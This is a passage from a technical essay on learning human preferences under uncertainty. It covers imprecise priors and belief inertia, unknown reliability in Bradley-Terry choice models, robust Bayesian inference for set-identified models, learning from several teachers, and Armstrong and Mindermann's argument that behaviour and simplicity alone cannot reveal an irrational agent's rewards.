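Joyce's defenders can reply that the fault lies in an extreme demand for evidence, and that precise probabilities have a similar problem, since someone who allows any single prior must allow ones that barely change in response to data. Vallinder grants part of this but sees two differences. First, a theory that permits a person to choose such a prior is less objectionable than one that requires her to include all of them. Second, any fixed beta prior, however slowly it changes, will eventually bring her close to the truth, while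 the range of the full set never narrows. The second difference seems more important for a machine that learns from people, because it remains even if there are no rules about which priors to hold.

Several philosophers respond by rejecting the completely vacuous starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rinard argues that it is never a legitimate state of belief, or at least that we never need it to describe anyone's beliefs. Clinton Castro and Casey Hart use the threat of inertia to argue against the view that evidence alone determines the set. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) maintains that inertia doesn't affect a large class of sets of priors. If the aim is to learn, these replies fit the mathematics better than Joyce's position, but they leave open which sets to rule out. Piatti and colleagues' theorem makes that harder to decide, because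 it shows that a set that is non-vacuous in some respects can allow effective learning from perfect observations and still be inert with noisy ones.

*Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences* (Moss, 2021) considers rules that apply to a set of priors as a whole, and offers them as a solution to inertia among other puzzles. Philosophers usually turn a rule for single priors into a rule for sets by requiring every member to obey it. A rule for the whole set might help by requiring, for example, that the range for θ narrow to less than 0.1 after a thousand answers. A single prior has no range, so it can neither satisfy nor violate this requirement. The requirement would therefore exclude the near-ignorant set without declaring any particular prior irrational, although many different smaller sets would satisfy it.

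Others would replace the method of updating. *Evidentialism, Inertia and Imprecise Probability* defends Henry Kyburg's system, in which updating each prior by Bayes' rule is only a special case, and argues that it avoids inertia in a very broad range of circumstances while still respecting the evidence. *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity* (Xu, 2025) identifies a further difficulty for the standard method. Because of inertia, someone's final beliefs can depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after the evidence came in. In preference learning, the equivalent would be a learner whose conclusions depend on when its designers added an option to the list.

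Vallinder favours either letting people choose their initial sets more freely or attaching a weight to each prior. Weights can change with the evidence even when the range doesn't. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the priors that put the chance of heads between 0.48 and 0.52 would carry most of the weight, and those that still put it far outside that range would carry very little. This gives the learner something to act on, but it must now decide how much weight each prior has at the start, which the set was supposed to make unnecessary. If the learner treats the weights as probabilities and averages over the priors, it has a single hierarchical prior again.

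## Feedback of unknown reliability

The learner in the previous section knew exactly how often its records were wrong. Usually nobody knows how reliable a person's answers are. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model therefore includes a reliability parameter, β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β·Δ*u*</sup>)

Here Δ*u* is the utility of A minus the utility of B. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the better option more consistently.

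The probability depends only on the product β·Δ*u*, so even unlimited answers would determine only that product. If someone picks A in 80 per cent of choices, the product is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Her answers fit a utility difference of 1.39 with β = 1, 0.69 with β = 2, or 13.9 with β = 0.1.

### One reliability for everything, or one for each topic

If β is positive and the same for all of a person's answers, not knowing it does little harm. A learner that assumes β = 1 recovers β·*u* instead of *u*, and both functions describe the same preferences because utilities have no fixed scale. The scale matters only when the learned utilities are combined with something else, such as another person's utilities or, in fine-tuning a language model, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In fine-tuning, multiplying the reward by β has the same effect as dividing that penalty by β.

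Reliability that varies is a bigger problem. Someone may answer carefully about flats she has visited and carelessly about jobs she has only read about, or her comparisons may follow her utilities more closely than her demonstrations do. A learner that assumes a constant reliability β will exaggerate the utility differences she judges carefully.

Suppose she prefers flat A to flat B in 80 per cent of choices and job C to job D in 95 per cent. The products are 1.39 and 2.94. She can't have both favourites, because job C is near flat B and job D is near flat A. If her utilities for flats and jobs add up, she should take job C with flat B when the difference between the jobs is larger than the difference between the flats. The ratio of the two differences is

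*R* = (2.94 / 1.39) × (β for flats / β for jobs)

| β for flats | β for jobs | *R* | Better package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.12 | job C, flat B |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8.50 | job C, flat B |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.85 | job D, flat A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.53 | job D, flat A |

If the learner knows only that each β is between 0.5 and 2, the identified set for *R* runs from about 0.53 to 8.5. More answers about these flats and jobs would make the estimate of 2.12 more precise, but the set would still extend a factor of four on either side of it. Without any bounds on β, *R* could be any positive number.

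### The part of a prior that data never revise

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, developed a method for problems of this kind, which are common in economics. Let θ stand for everything unknown, here the two utility differences and the two reliabilities. Let φ stand for the quantities that fix the probability of every possible answer, here the two products. The posterior for θ is then

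posterior of θ = average of (prior of θ given φ) over the posterior of φ

Feedback revises the prior for φ but never the prior for θ given φ, because all values of θ with the same φ give every answer the same probability. Giacomini and Kitagawa call these the revisable and the unrevisable prior.

Their method keeps a single revisable prior and admits every possible unrevisable one, as long as it puts all its probability on values of θ that are consistent with φ. Updating each of the resulting priors by Bayes' rule gives a class of posteriors. Some members of this class put all their probability at one end of the identified set, so the ends determine the results. For a single number such as *R*, the calculation takes five steps:

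1. Choose a prior for φ and update it on the answers.
2. Draw a value of φ from the posterior. If no value of θ fits it, discard it and draw again.
3. Find the smallest and largest *R* consistent with the draw. Here they are a quarter of the ratio of the products and four times that ratio.
4. Repeat many times, then average the smallest values and average the largest. These two averages are the ends of the set of posterior means, which contains the expected value of *R* under every posterior in the class.
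5. Find the shortest interval that contains both ends of the identified set in, say, 90 per cent of the draws. Every posterior in the class gives this interval, the robust credible region, a probability of at least 90 per cent.

The same draws give lower and upper probabilities for any claim about *R*. The lower probability is the share of draws in which the claim holds throughout the identified set, and the upper probability is the share in which it holds somewhere in the set.

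The table shows the method's results for the flats and jobs, with observed frequencies of exactly 80 and 95 per cent. The revisable prior is uniform over choice probabilities between 0.55 and 1. It excludes values closer to one half because *R* grows without limit as the difference between the flats approaches zero, so including them would make the average of *R* infinite.

| Answers to each question | Set of posterior means for *R* | 90% robust credible region | Probability that the job difference is larger |
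|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.54 to 8.6 | about 0.3 to 11.5 | below 0.01 to nearly 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 to 8.5 | about 0.5 to 8.8 | 0 to 1 |
| unlimited | 0.53 to 8.5 | 0.53 to 8.5 | 0 to 1 |

After 100 answers to each question, the set of posterior means is almost as small as it will get. The remaining answers mostly shrink the margin that the robust credible region adds for sampling error. No amount of data of this kind shows which package she should take.

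### What the set of posterior means converges to

Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the set of posterior means converges to the true identified set if that set is convex (has no gaps or dents). Otherwise the set of means converges to the identified set's convex hull, the smallest convex set containing it. The theorem assumes that the posterior for φ converges to the true value, that the identified set is bounded and changes continuously with φ near that value, and that the set's endpoints have a finite moment of order slightly above one.

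The theorem refers to the hull because an identified set can have a gap. Suppose the labels on a form may have been swapped, so that β is either 1 or −1, and the recorded answers favour A, with the product of β and the utility difference equal to 1.39. The utility difference is then either 1.39 or −1.39. A posterior that gives these values equal weight has a mean of zero, and varying the weights produces every mean from −1.39 to 1.39, although only the two ends fit the answers. Giacomini and Kitagawa also prove that the whole identified set, computed for each draw of φ, converges to the true one whether or not it is convex. Step 3 finds only the two ends of the set, which can't reveal a gap, so a learner who expects gaps should compute the whole set for each draw and report it as well as the means.

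Unlike the near-ignorant sets in the previous section, this class of priors lets the learner learn from noisy answers, because it leaves the learner ignorant only about what the answers could never reveal. Giacomini and Kitagawa use a single prior for everything else, and one practical reason they give is that a class of posteriors might not converge.

They also prove that, in large samples and under stricter conditions, a 90 per cent robust credible region contains the whole true identified set in at least 90 per cent of repeated samples. When the quantity being estimated is a single number, the conditions require the ends of the set to be smooth functions of φ with non-zero slopes. Because the region has to contain the whole set, it is wider than an interval that only has to contain the true value.

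None of these results tests the bounds on β. Any two positive products are compatible with reliabilities between 0.5 and 2, because some choice of utility differences will produce them. If her true reliability about jobs is 0.2, the true *R* may lie outside the set on which the posteriors settle, and this cannot be detected from the answers.

### What a single prior does instead

A learner with a single prior gets a narrower range for *R* from the same data. If its prior on each β is log-uniform between 0.5 and 2, independent of the other β and of the products, then after unlimited answers its 95 per cent credible interval for *R* runs from 0.72 to 6.2, strictly inside the identified set. It assigns 90 per cent probability to the difference between the jobs being larger. A second learner, whose prior assumes that people answer more carefully about jobs, places β between 0.5 and 1 for flats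 and between 1 and 2 for jobs. It assigns that conclusion a probability of only 58 per cent. The two learners never converge, even though they have seen the same answers and agree exactly on both products.

Giacomini and Kitagawa credit Poirier (1998) with showing that the prior's influence doesn't fade when the data leave several parameter values possible, and Moon and Schorfheide (2012) with showing that Bayesian intervals can end up inside the identified set. The common practice of assuming one β for everything is an extreme case. It amounts to putting all the prior probability on the two reliabilities being equal, which no data can revise, and the interval shrinks to the single value 2.12.

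Giacomini and Kitagawa measure how much an unrevisable prior contributes by comparing the width of its credible interval with that of the robust credible region. With unlimited answers, the even prior above makes the interval 31 per cent narrower than the region, and all of that reduction comes from the prior. A similar calculation measures the value of an assumption. If the learner could justify bounds of 0.8 and 1.25 on each β, *R* would lie between 1.36 and 3.32. That range is 75 per cent narrower than the original and settles the choice of package in favour of job C.

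Giacomini and Kitagawa used quarterly data from 1965 to 2006 to estimate how US output responds to a rise in interest rates. The standard Bayesian intervals were 20 to 40 per cent shorter than the robust ones in every model. In one model, which assumed that output doesn't react immediately, the standard analysis suggested that output later falls. But the lower probability of a fall was very low, so the conclusion came largely from the unrevisable prior.

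A defender of single priors could object that the class contains absurd members, such as a prior that is certain β is 0.5 for flats and 2 for jobs, and that people who run surveys often have some idea of which questions respondents find hard. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting the results from both the single prior and the class, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on the part of the prior that the data can't revise. Reporting both seems right when the single prior rests on real knowledge of the respondents. A default β that someone chose for convenience is harder to defend, because the data will never correct it.

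### Majorities and questions that cross topics

A learner can avoid the problem by using only the majority answer to each question. If β is positive, a person picks the better option more than half the time, however unreliable she is. With enough repetitions, the majority answer is therefore as good as an error-free one, even if β differs from question to question. The learner loses the size of each utility difference, which it could infer if the noise were known, but it can recover sizes by asking about gambles.

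Suppose she now has flat B and job D, and we offer her either a move to flat A for certain or a chance *p* of getting job C. If her utilities add up and she maximises expected utility, the majority answer switches at *p* = 1/*R*. A switch at 25 per cent would mean that *R* is 4, and the learner wouldn't need to know either β. However, this method needs many answers near the switch. If she picks the better option 52 per cent of the time, it takes about 2,500 answers before the majority is two standard errors from an even split. People also dislike answering the same question repeatedly, and their answers may not be independent.

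In August 2026, Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, published a preliminary paper with results for a broad class of choice models that includes inequalities like these. In their framework, known functions of the choice probabilities and the unknown parameters must all be at least zero. The majority rule has this form. If *x* describes a pair of options, *p*(*x*) is the probability of choosing the first, *d*(*x*) is the list of differences in their features and *w* is the list of weights, then

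(2*p*(*x*) − 1) × (*w* · *d*(*x*)) ≥ 0

for every pair that the person sees. Each probability above one half removes the weights under which the chosen option would be worse.

Tamer and Walker put a prior on the choice probabilities but not on the parameters behind them. Each draw of the probabilities gives one identified set, so a posterior for the probabilities gives a posterior for the set. They prove that this posterior concentrates on the true identified set when the model is correct and the set varies smoothly enough with the probabilities. Earlier methods of this kind often required researchers to sort continuous features, such as the size of a flat, into a few categories, which can lose information. Their method avoids this by using a flexible prior under which similar options tend to have similar choice probabilities.

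They also prove that the posterior probability of an empty identified set reveals, in the long run, whether the model is misspecified. In the flats and jobs example, suppose the learner keeps the bounds of 0.5 and 2 on β and also assumes that the difference between the jobs is at most half the difference between the flats. The smallest *R* that fits the true choice probabilities is 0.53, so the assumption must be false if the bounds are right. After 100 answers to each question, the probability that the set is empty is about 57 per cent, but after 10,000 it is above 99 per cent. The test can't detect a wrong assumption that still leaves some parameters possible, such as wrong bounds on β alone, however much data arrives.

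### Relative reliability from several teachers

Several people, often called teachers in this literature, can sometimes provide what one person's answers can't. Suppose they all have the same utilities, an assumption that a later section drops, and that each teacher has a single β for all questions. If Ann and Ben both compare the same pair, the ratio of their products is

(β<sub>Ann</sub> × Δ*u*) / (β<sub>Ben</sub> × Δ*u*) = β<sub>Ann</sub> / β<sub>Ben</sub>

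Suppose Ann and Ben choose between the same two options, and the difference in utility is the same for both. In a logistic choice model, the log-odds that a person picks the better option equal their reliability multiplied by that difference. If Ann picks the better option 88 per cent of the time and Ben 73 per cent, these products are about 2 and 1. The utility difference cancels when we divide one by the other, so Ann is about twice as reliable as Ben.

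This ratio solves one version of the flats and jobs problem. Suppose Ann answered the question about flats and Ben the one about jobs, again with results of 80 and 95 per cent. The learner multiplies 2.12 by Ann's reliability relative to Ben's and gets an *R* of 4.2, whereas before it could only place *R* between 0.53 and 8.5.

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, first circulated in 2023, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) prove that if all teachers compare the same pair of items, and the items have unequal utilities, the learner can recover every teacher's β up to a shared scale. Recovering the absolute values also requires knowing the utility difference for that pair. In simulations with two teachers whose true values were 0.01 and 1, they estimated both from 1,000 random steps and rescaled the larger estimate to 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider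 accurate. This is a typical error of about 0.25, so the procedure can distinguish a nearly random teacher from a good one but would not reliably distinguish a β of 0.01 from one of 0.2.

Once the learner knows the reliabilities, it can choose whom to ask. The most reliable teacher isn't always the best choice, because a teacher who never errs shows which option is better but not by how much. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) assume that the learner knows every β in advance and prove that the posterior converges to the true weights if every β is positive and finite.

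In a simulated restaurant recommender, Barnett and colleagues compared ways of choosing among 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4. Their method picked the teacher whose answer would most reduce the expected error. It asked reliable teachers first, to learn which restaurants were better, and then moved to less reliable ones to learn by how much. It clearly beat always asking the most reliable teacher.

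Freedman and colleagues extended the idea to a learner that must also decide when to stop asking and act. In one task, it recommended conferences to a student after consulting professors whose reliability, β, ranged from 0 to 50. The learner that chose its own teachers earned more reward and estimated utilities more accurately than one with randomly assigned teachers. But it too knew each professor's β from the start. The reason to consult an unreliable teacher is to infer a utility difference from the teacher's error rate, which the learner couldn't do without knowing β.

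### Learning utilities and reliabilities together

Teachers don't all have to compare the same pair. *Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, introduced an algorithm that jointly estimates the utilities and the ratios between teachers' reliabilities, without separate calibration questions. Like Freedman and colleagues, it assumes that all teachers share the same utilities. It also analyses how treating all teachers as equally reliable distorts the estimated utilities. Its method performed better in experiments where agents used the learned utilities as rewards.

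Joint estimation can work because a few unknowns determine many products. With 20 teachers and 50 items, there are 20 × 49 = 980 products, each a teacher's reliability multiplied by the utility difference between an item and a reference item. They depend on only 68 free numbers: 20 reliabilities and 49 utility differences, less one for the shared scale. The table of products has rank one, meaning each teacher's row is a multiple of every other's, so the learner can predict many products it hasn't observed.

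Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use this structure to learn from paid online workers, some of whom click at random to finish quickly. Each worker's β lies between −1 and 1, where 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 a random clicker and −1 someone who systematically gives the wrong answer. The algorithm alternates between two calculations. With the utilities held fixed, it estimates each worker's reliability as

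β = Σ *d* / (2 Σ κ *d*²)

where *d* is the estimated utility of the item the worker chose minus that of the item she rejected, and κ is a weight of at most 1/4 that is smaller for lopsided comparisons. A random clicker picks the worse item as often as the better one, so the sum of *d* is close to zero, and so is her β. The algorithm then holds the reliabilities fixed and solves a set of linear equations for the utilities. Each answer counts in proportion to the worker's β, so a random clicker's answers almost drop out and a contrarian's count in reverse.

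After each round, Shejole and colleagues shift the utilities to an average of zero and rescale them to a standard size, because the answers don't determine the average or the scale. They prove that no round makes the observed answers less probable and that the likelihood converges to a stationary point, though it may not be the best one. Their analysis assumes that workers and items are paired at random. They report that the method outperformed several alternatives and still worked well when many workers clicked at random.

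Allowing negative reliabilities creates another ambiguity. If we reverse the sign of every utility and every β, their products stay the same, so the answers fit equally well with the honest workers and the contrarians swapped. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that a fixed set of comparisons determines the rewards and the experts' reliabilities only up to a common rescaling that may reverse the sign. In its method, the reward's starting values determine which of the two solutions the algorithm reaches. The learner could determine the correct sign if it knew that even one teacher was honest.

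The comparisons must also be linked. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that even in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, the utilities of two items are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them. When reliabilities are unknown, the teachers must be linked too. If Ann compares only flats, Ben compares only jobs and nothing else connects the two, every value of β<sub>Ann</sub>/β<sub>Ben</sub> fits their answers, and the learner is again left with the range from 0.53 to 8.5.

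### When every teacher is careless about the same things

Joint estimation assumes that each teacher is equally reliable on every topic. If Ann is better at judging flats and Ben at judging jobs, the table of products no longer has rank one, and a learner with enough data can detect that the assumption is wrong. Barnett and colleagues leave this case to future work.

A weakness that all teachers share is harder to detect. Suppose everyone is twice as reliable about jobs as about flats. Every product for jobs doubles, but each teacher's row is still a multiple of the others, so the model fits perfectly. The learner concludes that *R* is 2.12 when the true value is 1.06, and more teachers would only make it more confident. This seems likely in practice because some subjects are harder than others for almost everyone. If one teacher's utilities differ from the others', the model may also mistake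 her disagreement for unreliability.

Other kinds of feedback can separate a utility from the noise around it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models people's momentary judgements of each reply to a prompt as normally distributed, with an average reward *r* and a standard deviation *s* that are specific to that reply. Comparisons alone can't identify *r* and *s*, since multiplying every *r* and *s* by the same number changes no preference. The paper proves that two additional labels for each reply identify both, if each label records how often the judgement exceeds a fixed threshold.

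For example, let "acceptable" mean a judgement above 0 and "excellent" a judgement above 1. If people judge a reply acceptable 84 per cent of the time and excellent 16 per cent of the time, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the average, so *r* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5. If the figures are 98 and 84 per cent, the thresholds lie about two and one standard deviations below the average, so *r* is about 2 and *s* about 1. The method assumes that the thresholds are the same for every reply. If people call a job "excellent" more readily than a flat, the labels will distort the comparison between jobs and flats, just as an unknown β did.

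## A person whose way of planning is unknown

Besides making random errors, people act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and follow habits, and a learner may not know which of these explains a given choice. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner who knows nothing about how a person turns preferences into behaviour can't rule out any reward function from that person's behaviour. It also argues that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Later researchers have made progress by adding assumptions about people that behaviour alone can't confirm.

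### Behaviour as the output of a planner

A planner is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything between what a person wants and what she does, including her reasoning, biases and habits. If *r* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π her policy, then

*p*(*r*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows the environment and the whole policy π, so observing more behaviour would not help. The learner has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and any pair that produces π fits the evidence. If the learner already knew that the planner was entropy-regularised, the policy would determine the reward up to one free number per state, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) also explains.

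Suppose a woman orders tea whenever a café offers her tea or coffee. She prefers one of the two drinks, and a planner can respond to each preference in two ways, so there are four possible planners:

| Planner | Order if she prefers tea | Order if she prefers coffee | Preference compatible with ordering tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better drink | tea | coffee | tea |
| Picks the worse drink | coffee | tea | coffee |
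| Always orders tea | tea | tea | either |
| Always orders coffee | coffee | coffee | neither |

Her orders rule out the last planner, but both preferences remain possible. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalises this by showing that for every policy π and every reward function *r*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*r*) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so every reward function stays in the candidate set.

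A prior over planners changes the probabilities but doesn't remove any candidates. Under each preference, two of the four planners order tea. If all four are equally likely whatever she prefers, tea has probability one half either way, and the posterior equals the prior. With a prior of 0.7 on "picks the better drink" and 0.1 on each of the others, tea has probability 0.8 if she prefers tea and 0.2 if she prefers coffee. A learner that began at even odds then becomes 80 per cent sure that she prefers tea. A thousand more orders of tea leave it at 80 per cent, because the prior odds among compatible pairs are unrevisable in the sense of the previous section.

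Watching her in other environments doesn't help either, although it does with optimal demonstrators. Suppose the café charges a dollar more for tea than for coffee and she still orders tea. Her order fits a rational person to whom tea is worth at least a dollar more than coffee, but it also fits someone who dislikes tea, dislikes spending money and always picks the worst option.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

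Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on the possible loss that comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, an agent's observed rewards may be wrong in any way, so the agent knows as little about the true reward as a learner that knows nothing about the planner.

The proof pairs each reward function with its reversal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent acts for *t* steps. Under the reversed function, a state worth *r* is worth 1 − *r*. The agent sees the same evidence in both cases and therefore acts the same way, so its two totals add up to *t*. Let *G* be its total under the original function, and let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could achieve. The agent's regret, the reward it loses by not acting optimally, is then

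regret under the original function = *M* − *G*

regret under the reversed function = (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m*

These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one is (*M* − *m*)/2 or more. For the reward function with the widest gap between *M* and *m*, this lower bound is half the largest regret any policy could have.

Suppose an assistant orders drinks for the woman in the café, and her preferred drink is worth 1 and the other 0. If the assistant always orders tea, it may lose all the value. If it alternates between the two drinks, it loses half the value whichever she prefers, and no strategy has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for discounted rewards. When the set of possible reward functions is uninformative enough, every policy risks losing at least half of the attainable value.

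These are worst-case results, and their proof applies only to a learner that cannot rule out the reversed reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle the matter

Researchers often deal with such results by favouring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A typical simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. Researchers might hope that this prior favours "she likes tea and usually gets what she likes" over perverse alternatives.

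The trouble is that three useless explanations, which they call degenerate pairs, are also very short:

| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of the tea orders |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and orders tea anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | All she wants is to do exactly what she does |
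| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst |

Each degenerate pair produces π and consists of little more than π itself. Applying the planner in the shortest compatible pair to its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If these steps together take at most *c* bits, every degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

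Reversing an explanation adds just as little to its length. Let −*p* be the planner that responds to any reward function as *p* would respond to its negative. Given −*r*, −*p* does what *p* would do given *r*, which is π. The pair (−*p*, −*r*) therefore fits the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs. So for every sensible account of what a person wants, there is an account of similar length in which she wants the opposite and always acts against what she wants.

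What counts as short depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long. The results therefore cover only languages in which the conversions above are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The parts of the argument have different standing:

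| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward function fits every policy (Theorem 1) | Proved |
| The worst-case regret is at least half the maximum | Proved, if every reward function is possible |
| The three degenerate pairs fit the policy (Lemma 6) | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest (Proposition 7) | Proved for reasonable languages |
| The reversed pair is about as simple as the original (Proposition 8) | Proved for reasonable languages |
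| The intended pair is far from the simplest (Conjecture 9) | Argued, not proved |
| Simplicity therefore can't pick out the intended pair (Theorem 2) | Informal; combines the claims above |

Without the conjecture, the intended pair could still be the simplest. If each degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, a simplicity prior would favour the intended pair over each of them by about a million to one.

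Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments for the conjecture. An acceptable pair must specify the size of every bias. One such bias is anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what is rational, so choosing a pair requires information that the policy doesn't contain. And despite centuries of work on human rationality, nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

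The argument from disagreement seems the strongest. If behaviour doesn't settle whether a habit is a bias, then a pair that does settle it contains extra information, which a shorter program could leave out. The argument fails only if some short program could compute people's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found such a program or ruled it out. The other arguments seem weaker. The intended pair could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. Physicists haven't finished their search for simple laws either, but few conclude that simplicity is a bad guide.

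The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Only a few bits separate it from the intended pair, and which of the two is shorter may depend on whether the language more easily describes what people seek or what they avoid. A learner shouldn't rely on this feature of the language to keep it from giving people the opposite of what they want.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the zero reward, and penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses specific models of behaviour and likewise finds that its results change little when it accounts for a learning algorithm's preference for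 certain reward functions.

### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions. These concern which reward functions are likely or what counts as rational, and they can't come from observation alone. They connect this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is. Modest assumptions can be enough in a simple case. In the café, if we assume that people don't always pick what they like less and don't order out of pure habit, it follows that she prefers tea.

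Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their motivating example is a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes she overvalues the present might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, when she misjudged how long the work would take.

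One method trained a neural network to act as the planner and inferred the rewards that made the network reproduce the observed behaviour. It assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough to identify the rewards, because someone who always minimises reward is consistent too. One version of the method therefore learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The other version, which had no known rewards, started from a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

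The demonstrators were simulated agents in grids of 14 by 14 squares. There was an optimal agent and five biased ones: two that overvalued immediate rewards, one that planned only a few steps ahead, one that was overconfident about where its moves would lead and one that was underconfident. Each also had a noisy version. The table gives the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

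| Assumption about the demonstrator | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans as in the tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Close to optimal, then adjusted to the data | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Optimal with noise | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Optimal, with exact planning instead of a network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Consistent across tasks, but not close to optimal | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

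Both versions beat the fixed assumptions on average, mainly because they handled noise better. Without noise, assuming optimality did equally well, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. The clearest sign that the network had learned a bias came from the noisy agents that overvalued immediate rewards. For these agents, the version with known rewards scored almost 99 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for assuming optimality with noise.

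Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network outweighed the benefit of learning the planner. This holds for demonstrators without noise, where exact planning did best. With noisy demonstrators, the learned planners did much better, although the comparison didn't include an exact planner that allowed for noise.

The last row of the table shows the practical effect of Theorem 1. The version without a near-optimal start predicted behaviour better than any other method but inferred almost worthless rewards, so a learner that chose its model by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worst rewards. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72 per cent of actions in grids with rearranged walls, compared with 64 per cent for the version with a near-optimal start. Exact planning recovered 98 per cent of that demonstrator's reward but predicted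 only 26 per cent of its actions, partly because several actions are often equally good.

Neither version weakens the theorem, because each excludes most planners in advance. The version with known rewards needs someone to state what the demonstrator wanted in 7,000 tasks, which is easy for a simulated agent but not for a person. It also assumes that the demonstrator's biases carry over to new tasks, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. In the version with a near-optimal start, the reversed explanation would fit the data equally well, and is excluded in practice only because training begins far from it.

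### Listing the biases in advance

A learner can also restrict itself to biases that psychologists have already described. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences together with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue the immediate present. Their model divides the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *k·d*, and the learner has to infer *k*. If *k* = 1 and each step is a day, 100 dollars today is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, so the person prefers the 100 dollars. But 100 dollars in 30 days is worth 3.23 and 110 dollars in 31 days is worth 3.44, so she plans to wait for the 110 dollars. When the 30th day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the 100 dollars.

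In one example, someone walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. If she didn't foresee the temptation, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, or she wouldn't have set out for it. The difference can't be too large, or she would have kept walking. Someone who did foresee the temptation might take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. But the longer route also passes a noodle shop that is closed, so a person who takes it may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Both explanations have some probability in the posterior.

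In another example, the person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, while Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. They asked 50 people the same question, and 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of seven points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people make the same inference as the model.

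Their model avoids the no-free-lunch result because it considers only a short list of planners. Its reliability parameter is never negative, so it can't represent someone who systematically chooses the worse option. It has to interpret any bias outside the list as noise or as a preference. Comparing its inferences with human judgments tests whether its assumptions match the ones people make about each other, but not whether those assumptions are true.

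Even a short list of possible ways of planning can leave the reward function uncertain. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) assumes that several demonstrators share a reward function and plan well, but that their discount factors are unknown. With two demonstrators in a toy task, every pair of discount factors tested was compatible with some reward function, and about 40 per cent of those reward functions transferred badly to new tasks. In other tasks, designed for the experiments, only the true discount factors fitted.

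A person's bias can make her behaviour more informative if the learner knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid in which a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole whatever her preferences are, so the learner can't infer them from her move. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for whichever of two rewards she values more. If the learner assumed she was rational, it would misread her move.

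### What people say about each other's mistakes

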